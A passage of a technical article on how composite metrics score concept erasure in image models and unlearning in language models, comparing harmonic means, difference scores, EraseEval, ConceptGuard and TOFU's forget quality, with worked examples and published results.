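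The top three methods balance erasure and retention so well that their harmonic and arithmetic means are almost equal. RECE scores higher than UCE on the arithmetic mean but much lower on the harmonic mean. Other measurements support the harmonic order: RECE's FID on ordinary captions was 140.08, compared with 28.07 for UCE, and its CLIP score was about half the unedited model's. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) erases about half of what it should erase and keeps about half of what it should keep. It ranks last on the arithmetic mean, below the unedited model, but fifth on the harmonic mean.

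The order can also change among models that are nearly equal. Lu and colleagues tested versions of MACE that trained only the "value" matrices, which determine what each word of a prompt contributes to the picture, and varied the number of training steps:

| Training steps | E | R | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.23 | 38.65 | 68.94 | 55.63 |
| 25 | 96.72 | 62.74 | 79.73 | 76.11 |
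| 10 | 89.53 | 77.81 | 83.67 | 83.26 |
| 5 | 87.28 | 80.45 | 83.87 | 83.73 |
| 3 | 85.54 | 81.70 | 83.62 | 83.58 |
| 1 | 84.61 | 82.37 | 83.49 | 83.48 |

Ten steps score higher than three on the recalculated arithmetic mean (83.67 against 83.62) but lower on the harmonic mean (83.26 against 83.58). The order reverses because the harmonic mean penalises imbalance, which lowers the score by 0.41 points after ten steps and by 0.04 after three. Each accuracy comes from 2,500 images and has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so neither order is evidence that one setting is better. Five steps score highest on both means, by similarly small margins.

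Sometimes the choice of mean does not change the ranking. In the main test on ten kinds of object, the published harmonic means rank the seven methods in the order MACE, UCE, ESD-u, ESD-x, SLD-M, FMN and concept ablation. (SLD-M steers the model away from unsafe content during generation.) An arithmetic mean of the three averaged scores gives the same order, although it raises concept ablation's score from 3.6 to 38.9.

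### Terms, averages and zeros

Two papers can both report a harmonic mean and still mean different things by it. One reason is the number of terms. If a score has two erasure terms and one retention term, and both erasure terms equal E, then

H = 3/(1/E + 1/E + 1/R) = 1/[(2/3)/E + (1/3)/R].

A harmonic mean of two erasure terms and one retention term puts two thirds of the weight on erasure. MACE's object score has this form, and the score for ROME similarly has two terms for making the edit and one for limiting its side effects. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* puts more weight on retention, with one term for erasure and two for things the model should keep.

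Sun and colleagues use the same symbol as MACE for their object score, Hₒ, but leave out the synonym term. For UCE with airplanes erased, both papers report a target accuracy of 40.32% and a retained accuracy of 98.79%. Yet Hₒ is 64.09 in the MACE paper and 74.41 in the newer one, because the MACE score also counts synonyms such as "jet", which UCE left recognisable in about half of the images. For automobiles, MACE scores higher than UCE with the synonym term (91.15 to 82.12) but lower without it (94.09 to 97.11).

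An evaluator who wants to weight erasure and retention equally can average the two erasure scores first and then combine the result with R. Leaving out synonyms would also restore the balance, but the evaluation would then miss a model that still generates automobiles when prompted with "car".

Results for several concepts raise another question, whether to compute a harmonic mean for each concept and average those, or to average E and R first. Invented results for two methods that each erased two concepts, one at a time, show that the order of these steps can matter:

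| Method | E and R, first concept | E and R, second concept | Average of the harmonic means | Harmonic mean of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.00, 0.65 | 0.65, 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Method B produces two lopsided models whose opposite faults cancel out when the scores are averaged before the harmonic mean is taken. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, analysed the same ambiguity for precision and recall. They proved that the harmonic mean of the averages is always at least as high as the average of the harmonic means, and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. The gap approaches 0.5 when half of the classes have precision near 1 and recall near 0, and the other half have the reverse. They also showed that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently, and they recommend taking the harmonic mean for each class first and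 then averaging.

Erasure papers use both versions. In the MACE paper, Lu and colleagues report an average of 85.48 for UCE over ten objects, while the harmonic mean of its averaged scores would be 86.35. Their published figure is lower than the recalculated one for every method, as expected if they averaged the separate harmonic means. The gap is widest for SLD-M, at 26.32 against 28.89. Sun and colleagues average the accuracies first. They report 87.16 for SPEED over five objects, while averaging the five separate harmonic means would give 85.17. Averaging first partly hides SPEED's failure to erase airplanes, which remained recognisable in 57.78% of images.

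Opitz and Burst's recommendation suits these object tests because each object has its own edited model and users would receive only one of those models. When one edit erases 100 celebrities from a single model, R describes the whole model and there is only one pair of scores to join. That pair can still hide the edit's complete failure to erase a few of the celebrities.

The harmonic mean also needs a rule for zeros. The formula with reciprocals divides by zero if either score is 0. The form 2ER/(E + R) gives 0 when one score is 0 but is undefined when both are, and Opitz and Burst set the result to 0 in that case. Replacing zeros with a small constant also avoids division by zero, but the choice of constant can change the result considerably. If two of three scores are 1 and the third is 0, a constant of 0.01 gives a harmonic mean of 0.03, while a constant of 0.1 gives 0.25.

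The Erasing-Retention-Robustness score, eval-learn's *ERR*, illustrates both the weighting and the zero rule. The eval-learn software computes it for models with nudity erased, from three sets of prompts:

- up to 50 I2P prompts that focus on nudity, for forgetting;
- up to 20 harmless prompts, for retention;
- up to 50 adversarial prompts, for robustness.

CLIP evaluates the images, and ERR is the harmonic mean of the three accuracies, two of which measure erasure. A technique that forgets perfectly but retains nothing scores 0. When a score is poor, the documentation recommends checking the separate accuracies.

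### What MACE's difference score leaves out

For art styles, Lu and colleagues use a difference instead of a harmonic mean. They erased 100 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept 100 others, then measured the CLIP score between images and prompts such as "Image in the style of" followed by the artist's name. The composite score is the average CLIP score for the kept artists minus that for the erased artists:

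| Model | Erased artists | Kept artists | Difference | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 | 77.72 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 0.32 | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 | 17.07 |
| SLD-M | 28.49 | 27.89 | −0.60 | 17.95 |
| Concept ablation | 29.26 | 28.54 | −0.72 | 14.08 |
| FMN | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 13.99 |
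| Unedited | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 14.04 |

The formula covers only prompts that name artists, so UCE ranks a clear second even though its images for ordinary captions collapse. If the 100 kept artists were on UCE's list of concepts to preserve, the score measured retention only for artists that the edit had protected.

Subtracting one group's score from the other's also cancels any loss that affects both groups equally. ESD-u lowered the CLIP score by about 10 points for erased artists and 9 for kept ones, so it removed styles almost indiscriminately. Concept ablation barely changed either score. The two methods' composite scores differ by only 0.61 points and don't show that the methods failed in opposite ways.

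Combining the same two measurements with a harmonic mean, or any other formula, would not have revealed UCE's collapse either, because neither measurement covers that damage.

### The case against the harmonic mean

The most fundamental objection to the harmonic mean is that it sets an exchange rate between erasure (E) and retention (R) that nobody chose. Christen and colleagues accept that returns may diminish, but point out that the geometric mean also has this property, so the choice of the harmonic mean "seems arbitrary". A point of retention is worth E/R points of erasure under the geometric mean and (E/R)² points under the harmonic mean. When E is 0.90 and R is 0.30, it is worth three points under the geometric mean and nine under the harmonic mean.

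Christen and colleagues also rewrite the harmonic mean as a weighted arithmetic mean. In terms of erasure and retention,

H = [R/(E + R)]·E + [E/(E + R)]·R.

The weights depend on the scores of the model being judged. In the celebrity test for MACE, retention has a weight of 53% for the finished version, 76% for the version with the weighted sum, and 4% for the unedited model. Christen and colleagues regard this as a flaw, because it judges each method by a different standard. A defender could answer that the shift is deliberate, since it gives more weight to whatever a model does worst. Both descriptions are accurate, but the defence explains why the weights should shift without explaining why they should shift by this amount.

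The harmonic mean is also sensitive to how the evaluator scales the inputs. Dividing every method's R by the unedited model's value can change how methods rank by harmonic or arithmetic mean. The ranking by geometric mean stays the same unless a cap applies, because the division multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor.

H is also sensitive to noise because the lower score influences it more, even when that score is the less reliable measurement. In ERR, retention depends on at most 20 prompts. Suppose a model scores 0.90 for forgetting, 0.90 for robustness and 0.50 for retention, with one image per prompt. Its ERR is 0.71. One more failure among the 20 retention images lowers this by 3.6 points, while one more among the 50 forgetting images lowers it by 0.4. The 95% interval for retention runs from about 0.28 to 0.72, which corresponds to an ERR between 0.52 and 0.83. Two methods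 could therefore differ by 20 points in ERR without any real difference in retention.

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, calls the F-measure unsuitable for most uses. Christen and colleagues report one of his arguments, that averaging several F-measures is meaningless because the F-measure, unlike precision or recall, is not a proportion of anything. This conflicts with the advice of Opitz and Burst. For erasure, the objection is sound if readers interpret the average as a probability, but it matters less if they only use it to rank methods on the same list of concepts.

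Finally, very different models can have almost the same harmonic mean. MACE scores 46.7 without its add-on modules and 48.7 with the weighted sum, but the first version still produces two thirds of the erased celebrities and the second has lost two thirds of the celebrities it should have kept. Any single number has this problem, so Christen and colleagues say that the F-measure should never appear without precision and recall. For the same reason, the harmonic mean should not appear without E and R.

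### Weights and minimum standards

An evaluator who objects to the default exchange rate can choose another. With a weight w on erasure, the harmonic mean becomes

H = 1/[w/E + (1 − w)/R],

and a point of retention is then worth [(1 − w)/w]·(E/R)² points of erasure. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that the weights should come from considerations outside the measure, which here means the purpose of the edit. Someone who releases weights that could produce abusive images of real people might give erasure a weight of 0.8, while someone who removes a brand's logo might prefer equal weights.

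According to *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014), most researchers treat equal weights as a neutral default that needs no justification, even though a slight change in the weights can substantially alter a ranking. A paper can address this by reporting the weights at which the order changes. In the celebrity test by Sun and colleagues, RECE overtakes UCE on the harmonic mean only if erasure gets more than 70% of the weight. On the arithmetic mean, 49% is enough, so a small shift from equal weights can reverse the order.

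Another option is to set a minimum standard for retention, discard every method that fails it and rank the rest by erasure. Among the methods that pass, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much retention to trade for erasure, and measurements such as FID don't need converting to a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring an FID below 20 in Lu and colleagues' style test would have excluded only UCE of the seven methods. They informally expect FID and CLIP score to stay within a reasonable range, but they don't state limits or include this standard in their composite score.

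The weakness of a floor is that a very small difference in R can decide which method wins. If the celebrity test for MACE required an R of at least 0.80, the finished version would win. If it required 0.85, the finished version would fail with 0.846 and the version without add-on modules would pass with 0.851, even though its E is only 0.32. This 0.005 difference in R is well within sampling error. A floor is therefore most useful when the evaluator sets it before seeing the results and treats methods close to it as undecided.

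The Unanimous Improvement Ratio uses neither weights nor floors. It counts the test cases in which one method is at least as good as another on every measure, subtracts the cases in which the reverse is true, and divides by the total number of cases. Cases in which each method wins on one measure count for neither. On the five objects for which Sun and colleagues published separate results, UCE beats MACE on both E and R for automobiles and deer, MACE beats UCE on both for cats, and each wins on one measure for airplanes and birds. The ratio is 0.2 in UCE's favour, whereas the published harmonic mean favours MACE by 94.23 to 91.83. MACE leads on the harmonic mean because UCE left airplanes recognisable in 40% of images. This failure doesn't count against UCE in the ratio because UCE kept slightly more of the other objects when airplanes were erased.

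## Blank images, nonsense and refusals

A detector that checks only for the target gives full credit to a black image or visual noise. ROUGE does the same for "I don't know" and random syllables, because they usually share no words with the answer the model should forget. Whether a composite score exposes these outputs depends on which prompts produce them.

### Damage everywhere and damage on the target alone

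Suppose three different edits each remove Bill Clinton from an image model. The figures are invented:

| Images for Clinton prompts | Images for other prompts | E | R | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| noise | as before | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| a different man | as before | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The model that always draws noise has an R of 0, so its harmonic mean is also 0. The other two models have identical values of E and R, so any formula that uses only E and R gives them the same score. To tell them apart, the evaluator must also measure the quality of their outputs for target prompts.

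If R comes from a multiple-choice test, it can miss even general damage. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) warns that MMLU favours language models that can no longer write fluently, such as those trained with GradDiff, because the scoring only compares the probabilities of the answer options. The paper also uses AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, to check how repetitive a model's answers are and how a judge model rates them against the unedited model's answers. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) uses AlpacaEval to measure coherence. These checks make R more reliable, but AlpacaEval's instructions are general, so a model that writes nonsense only about the target would still pass.

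### Counting faces

A simple check for celebrity erasure is whether the edited model still draws a person. Lu and colleagues prompted their edited models for erased celebrities and measured the share of images that showed a face. ESD-u and ESD-x erased the celebrities effectively but produced a lower share of images with faces, and Lu and colleagues call the outcomes unpredictable and uncontrollable. They present the shares only in a chart and leave them out of the harmonic mean, which therefore does not penalize ESD for producing fewer faces.

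Including the face share in the harmonic mean can lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a model has an E of 0.95 and an R of 0.90, but only 20% of its images for erased celebrities show a face. The harmonic mean is 0.92 without the face share and 0.42 with it.

Measuring the face share separately from E can still mislead, because images of the target also count towards the face share. If half of the images still show Clinton and the other half show noise, E and the face share are both 0.5, even though no image shows a different person. Counting only images that show a face other than Clinton's avoids this problem and gives a score of 0 here.

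The face test also suits MACE's design. During training, Lu and colleagues replaced the names of erased celebrities with "a person" or "a woman", so the method should produce faces. For objects, they used randomly chosen replacements, such as "forest" for cats and "sky" for dogs, because they found no suitable broader category. MACE would probably score poorly on a test that required another animal in place of an erased cat.

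### EraseEval

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, introduced EraseEval, which tests target prompts for more than the absence of the target. Their ideal response to "a photo of Elon Musk" after erasure is a photo of some other human. The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- M₁ tests prompts that name the target. GPT-4o captions one image from the unedited model and one from the edited model, and M₁ is the cosine similarity between the two captions' vectors.
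- M₂ tests prompts that suggest the target without naming it, such as a lone oak under a swirling starry night for Van Gogh's style. It compares the images' vectors directly.
- M₃ is the edited model's CLIP score on ordinary captions divided by the unedited model's, with a maximum of 1.
- M₄ is 2 minus the edited model's CMMD divided by the unedited model's, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It reaches 0 when the edit doubles the CMMD.

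For M₁ and M₂, an image counts as 0 if two separate checks both find the target in it. The composite score is the geometric mean,

M = (M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · M₄)^¼.

GPT-4o also wrote the prompts for M₁ and M₂. It had up to five attempts at each to find a prompt from which unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated the target. When this failed, Fuchi and Takagi wrote prompts themselves or took them from an existing benchmark. They used 1,000 COCO captions for M₃ and M₄.

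They tested 11 methods on 18 concepts: six objects, four art styles, four characters or logos, and four celebrities. These are some of the results for art styles:

| Method | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ | M₄ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0.964 | 0.415 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.790 |
| UCE | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.749 |
| MACE | 0.949 | 0.294 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.721 |
| ESD | 0.953 | 0.178 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.641 |
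| SDD | 0.941 | 0.578 | 0.335 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After fine-tuning with SDD (Safe Distillation Diffusion), the model's images matched ordinary captions only about a third as well as before, and the CMMD at least doubled. This collapse occurred for all 18 concepts. Fuchi and Takagi reimplemented every method, so SDD's developers might have got better results. SDD's composite score is rightly 0, but only because of M₃ and M₄. Its M₂ for styles is the highest of all 11 methods because the damaged model can no longer draw much of anything, including Van Gogh's style.

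M₁ hardly measures whether the edited model still follows the rest of a target prompt, which was its purpose. SDD scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on every concept, and the other methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the concepts they appear to have erased completely. Captions of very different images evidently still have similar vectors, so M₁ mainly reflects how often the target was absent. For example, when UCE erased dogs, M₁ was 0.19, which is about what two successes in ten images would give.

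This leaves EraseEval open to the problem it was designed to solve. A hypothetical model could produce SDD's ruined images for any prompt related to an erased style and normal images for everything else. With SDD's M₁ and M₂, and with M₃ and M₄ at 1, its composite score would be 0.86, higher than any of the 11 real methods achieved on styles. A remedy would be to measure the caption similarity of unrelated images and treat that value as 0, just as evaluators subtract the chance level from multiple-choice results.

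EraseEval shows that the difficulty of erasure varies greatly between concepts. ESD scored 0 on M₁ for cats, dogs and frogs, but about 0.97 for golf balls, petrol pumps and tench (a fish). The second group comes from Imagenette, a small set of ImageNet classes that many erasure papers use. The best method also depended on the type of concept. Receler scored highest on objects (0.877) and styles, LocoEdit on characters and logos (0.898), and FMN on celebrities (0.904). On characters and logos, however, LocoEdit, MACE and FMN were within 0.002 of each other, which is too close to rank them with so few images per concept.

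The composite scores also hide complete failures on single concepts, because Fuchi and Takagi average each part over the concepts before taking the geometric mean. ESD had an M₂ of 0 for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai, so its composite score for each would be 0. By this measure, ESD successfully erased only the style of the contemporary artist Greg Rutkowski, with an M₂ of 0.71. Taking the geometric mean for each artist and then averaging would lower ESD's style score from 0.64 to 0.23, but Receler's only from 0.79 to 0.74.

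### Nonsense in text

For language models, Dorna and colleagues use a classifier to estimate whether the edited model's answers to forget-set questions are gibberish, and call the result *forget fluency*. Their utility score is the harmonic mean of forget fluency and model utility, both rescaled by the unedited model's results. Model utility is the nine-part retention score from TOFU.

Combining model utility and fluency this way penalises nonsense but doesn't show which of the two fell. After erasure with RMU, utility was 0.61. Fluency could have been as low as 0.44 with model utility intact, or the reverse. Fluency also carries little weight when Dorna and colleagues select models by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, because half of the weight goes to forgetting and a quarter each to model utility and fluency.

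Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, make the quality of text about the target a separate criterion. An edit must meet four criteria: *innocence* (the model lacks the target knowledge), *specificity* (it keeps its other abilities), *seamlessness* (it still writes fluently when a prompt concerns the target) and robustness to attacks. To measure seamlessness, they have the edited model continue forget-set prompts and compute the perplexity of the text with a different language model. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so predictable text has a low value. If the edited model scored its own text, it could assign high probabilities to nonsense, which would then have a low perplexity.

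Their method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), competed with RMU on three smaller models. In the table, the WMDP column covers only the biology questions:

| Model | Edit | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 64.4 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama3-8B | none | 71.2 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
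| | ELM | 33.3 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | none | 71.3 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

Unlearning in Zephyr-7B provides a real example of damage that E and R don't measure. When both accuracies are corrected for guessing and for the unedited model's results, RMU scores 0.86 on E and 0.97 on R, and ELM scores 0.88 and 0.94, so both have a harmonic mean of 0.91. But RMU's text on hazardous topics was far less natural, with a perplexity about four times the unedited model's.

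The Llama3-8B results show a flaw in using perplexity to measure fluency. Both edited models had lower perplexity than the unedited one, as if erasure had improved their writing, and RMU had the lowest even though it reduced the model's MMLU score by 22 points. Repetition is the likely explanation, because a model that keeps repeating a phrase produces very predictable text. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues conclude that ELM writes more fluently than its competitors, but on Llama3-8B-Instruct it had the highest perplexity. RMU also removed much less knowledge from that model, so less disruption to its text would be expected. A better test would compare an edited model's perplexity with the unedited model's and count a deviation in either direction as damage.

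*Decouple to Forget* (2026) uses a "linguistic score" to detect damage that perplexity misses. The score depends partly on how many words a text contains, how many different words it uses, and how many words occur only once, so an answer that repeats one phrase scores badly.

Many recent papers use another language model to judge the text. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) samples 200 forget-set questions from TOFU and has Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each answer for naturalness and for distance in meaning from the forgotten answer. The naturalness rating penalizes nonsense, which word overlap rewards. The distance rating catches answers that reveal the forgotten fact in different words, which word overlap misses. Both ratings are needed because the original answer would score high on naturalness and gibberish would score high on distance.

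*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) uses a judge to compare the grammar of answers from two edited models. RMU steers the network's activations towards a random vector. Steering them towards a vector that represents a meaningful concept produced more coherent text. This suggests that the nonsense is partly a result of where the method sends the activations, and not an unavoidable effect of forgetting.

### What should take the target's place

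A fluency check excludes gibberish, but refusals, false answers and even the original answer pass if they are well written. To test more than fluency, an evaluator has to decide what the model should produce instead of the target, and researchers disagree about this.

Some evaluations accept refusals. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) instructs a judge to rate answers for coherence from 0 to 10 and to give a clear refusal 9 or 10. The unlearning methods IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to answer "I don't know".

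For dangerous knowledge, refusal is an acceptable result and often the best one. The user learns that no help is available, and there is no need to hide that a model avoids the subject of biological weapons. A plausible but false answer could be worse, since someone who followed false instructions for handling a pathogen might get hurt. But Xu and colleagues point out that a refusal does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

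When a model has been edited to remove private information, its refusals can reveal whose information was removed. Suppose a company has removed 20 of the 10,000 people a model could answer questions about. The edited model refuses 95% of the time for the removed people and 1% of the time for the others. Somebody who asks once about each person gets about 119 refusals, 19 of them for removed people. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a person was removed from 0.2% to 16%. Repeating the questions would narrow the list further. A person who asked to be forgotten may not want others to learn of the request.

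Others prefer that the model substitute a related concept. Fuchi and Takagi suggest a generic robot in place of R2-D2 and impressionism in place of Monet, and Lu and colleagues similarly want the model to fall back on a broader category. This works well for images, because a picture of another robot doesn't mislead anyone. In text, the substitute is often false. AltPO, one of the methods that Dorna and colleagues tested, trains the model to prefer plausible alternative facts that it invents itself. This is a poor way to protect someone's reputation, because a user who asks where an author was born would get a confident wrong answer.

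Invented facts do not necessarily hide the edit, either. Dorna and colleagues tested how well an attacker could detect which texts were in the training data, and compared each edited model's result with that of a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the reference, AltPO, which trains the model to give invented facts, scored 0.06, the same as IdkDPO, which trains it to refuse.

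The remaining proposal is that the model should respond as if it had never learned the target. ELM approximates this by asking the unedited model to imagine two writers, an expert on bioweapons and a novice. For each possible next token x, with the preceding text as context, the edited model learns the probability

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η,

where η sets the strength of the edit. Tokens that an expert would be more likely to write become less probable, and tokens that a novice would be more likely to write become more probable. Suppose there are only two candidates, a precise technical term and a vague word, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An expert would use them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a novice with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 0.14 for the technical term and 0.86 for the vague word.

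The novice is the model's imitation of someone who lacks the knowledge, and that imitation may be poor. Smaller models sometimes became incoherent when trained with this objective alone, so Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues trained them further on fluent text. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did not need this. A model that really lacked the knowledge might refuse, guess or make things up, depending on the rest of its training, so there is no single correct answer to expect from it.

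An evaluator can at least state the intended output in advance. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) chooses a safe response for each forget-set question, trains the model to give it, and measures word overlap between the model's actual response and the chosen one. Nonsense then scores badly even if it avoids the forgotten answer. The weakness is again the word overlap. If the chosen response is "I cannot answer this" and the model replies "I don't know", the two share one word and score only 0.29, though few users would care about the difference.

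### Harmful and legitimate uses of one concept

Refusing every question about a dangerous subject would also turn away people with good reasons to ask. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether unlearning can remove the harmful uses of a concept and keep the legitimate ones. Its benchmark contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples on 68 concepts. The most frequent concepts are cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information) and disinformation. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5. For each one, GPT-5 wrote a harmless question and answer about the same concept, with a similar length and structure.

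Kale and Harris first train a model on both halves of the pairs, then apply an unlearning method to the harmful half. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 judges the model's answers to new versions of the questions. It gives a harm score for harmful questions and a help score for harmless ones, and the difference is the *contextual separation*:

separation = help score − harm score.

This is the difference formula from the previous section, with 1 minus the harm score as E and the help score as R. A model that outputs only blanks scores 0. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

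| Model | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the pairs | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| After training on the pairs | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Refusal training | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Training on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

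Gradient ascent, combined here with training on the harmless half, removed nearly all harmful answers but also most of the helpful ones. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, it reduced both scores to below 0.1, for a separation of 0.01, so the model was about as useful as one that outputs blanks. UNDIAL, which lowers the model's confidence in the tokens of harmful answers, had almost as low a separation on that model, at 0.02. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods on both models, but reached only about half the separation of the reference model, which was never trained on the harmful half.

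RMU's separation rose with model size, from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter one, while SimNPO's was 0.41 at both 7 and 32 billion. The concepts that separated well also varied by model. Automation was among the three best concepts for three of the four methods on the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

Refusal training beat every unlearning method on both models where Kale and Harris tried it. They trained the original model on the harmless half and on the harmful prompts, pairing each harmful prompt with a brief refusal. The comparison favours refusal training, because that model never learned the harmful answers from the pairs and received extra examples of how to refuse. The model's help scores were lower than those of SimNPO and RMU, which suggests that it also refused some harmless questions. Kale and Harris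 present refusal training as a reference point, not a recommendation, because they did not test whether the underlying capability was gone.

Several features of the benchmark could make separation easier than it would be in practice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model might distinguish the two halves by style instead of purpose. The judge comes from the same family as the model that wrote the harmless answers and may rate that style more highly. Kale and Harris used the same untuned settings throughout, so some methods could score higher with tuning than they do in the table. They left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, where the case for refusing everything is strongest.

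ConceptGuard improves the measurement of R by choosing retained material as close to the target as possible, but it does not check the quality of answers to harmful questions. The harm score is based on harmful wording or intent, so a polite refusal, a novice's vague answer and a page of random symbols can all get the same low score. Applying the judge's coherence test to these answers as well would at least separate the random symbols from the other two.

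## Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A reference model retrained on only the retain set shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the target, and the edited model should behave the same way. By this standard, an edit can remove too much as well as too little. An erasure score, by contrast, keeps rising as the edited model suppresses the target further.

### Too much forgetting

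*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* gives an example from TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, where a question asks for the profession of the father of an author the model is meant to forget. Three reference models, trained with different random seeds, can only guess. They give "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of 15%, 41% and 18%. After unlearning with DPO, which trains the model to prefer refusals, the probability of that answer is about one in a billion. After gradient ascent, the model just repeats the word "narratives".

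*Over-erasure* means suppressing the target further than a model that never learned it would, and it can reveal that something was removed. The same researchers asked reference models for a Van Gogh style missing from their training images, and the models drew a wrong but consistent style, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds. Models edited with ESD or EDiff drew pictures with no particular style. Anyone who tried a list of painters could notice which name produced these styleless pictures. As with refusals, this matters mainly when the removal itself is private.

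### Forget quality, step by step

The TOFU benchmark turns resemblance to the reference model into a score called *forget quality*. It uses the truth ratio, which is low when a model favours the correct answer over wrong ones. The steps are:

1. Compute the truth ratio of every forget-set question for the edited model, and again for the reference model.
2. For each model, plot F(x), the share of questions with a truth ratio of x or less.
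3. Find the largest vertical gap between the two curves, D = max |F_edited(x) − F_reference(x)|. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
4. Convert D into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The p-value is the forget quality.

When both models answer the same n questions, the formula in the appendix of *TOFU* reduces to

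p = 2 exp(−nD²),

with a maximum of 1. Here is an invented example with five questions:

| Model | Truth ratios | D | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | | |
| Under-erased | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Over-erased | 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Three of the under-erased model's ratios are 0.5 or lower, and none of the reference model's are, so the gap is 0.6. The over-erased model's ratios are all above the reference model's highest, so its gap is 1. An ordinary erasure score would rank the over-erased model first because that model favours wrong answers most strongly, but forget quality ranks it last.

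Forget quality can still be high for a bad edit. *TOFU* warns that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, which can produce the same truth ratios as the reference model. The truth ratio also relies on a paraphrase of the correct answer, so it can miss memorised wording. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, gradient ascent on two authors improved the logarithm of forget quality from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited original answers word for word. When the researchers used the original answers instead of paraphrases, the figure was −31.05. (They describe these as base-10 logarithms, but 40 questions cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²³, so they are probably natural logarithms.)

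### Why a p-value makes an awkward score

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the gap. TOFU has forget sets of 40, 200 and 400 questions. For three sizes of gap, the formula gives:

| D | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.33 | 0.03 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, a gap of 0.10 passes with 40 or 200 questions and fails with 400. The bottom row matches a real case in *TOFU*, which compared a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on all 200 authors with a reference model on 400 questions. The p-value was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which implies a gap of about 0.33. With 40 questions, the same gap would give a p-value of 0.03, even though the model had forgotten nothing in either case. A high p-value therefore shows only that the test found no difference,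 which is easy to achieve with few questions.

Averages of p-values are hard to interpret. If one edit scores 0.90 and another 10⁻¹⁹, their average is 0.45, the same as for two edits that both score 0.45. Averaging the logarithms instead lets a single failure dominate the result. Logarithms of p-values are also never positive, which makes them unsuitable for a harmonic mean with a retention score.

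Differences between high p-values also mean little. *TOFU* compared three reference models with each other on questions that none of them had seen in training, and the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. If a composite score multiplies forget quality by model utility, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* does, a p-value of 0.99 gives a score 29% higher than 0.77 would at the same utility.

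### Privacy leakage in MUSE

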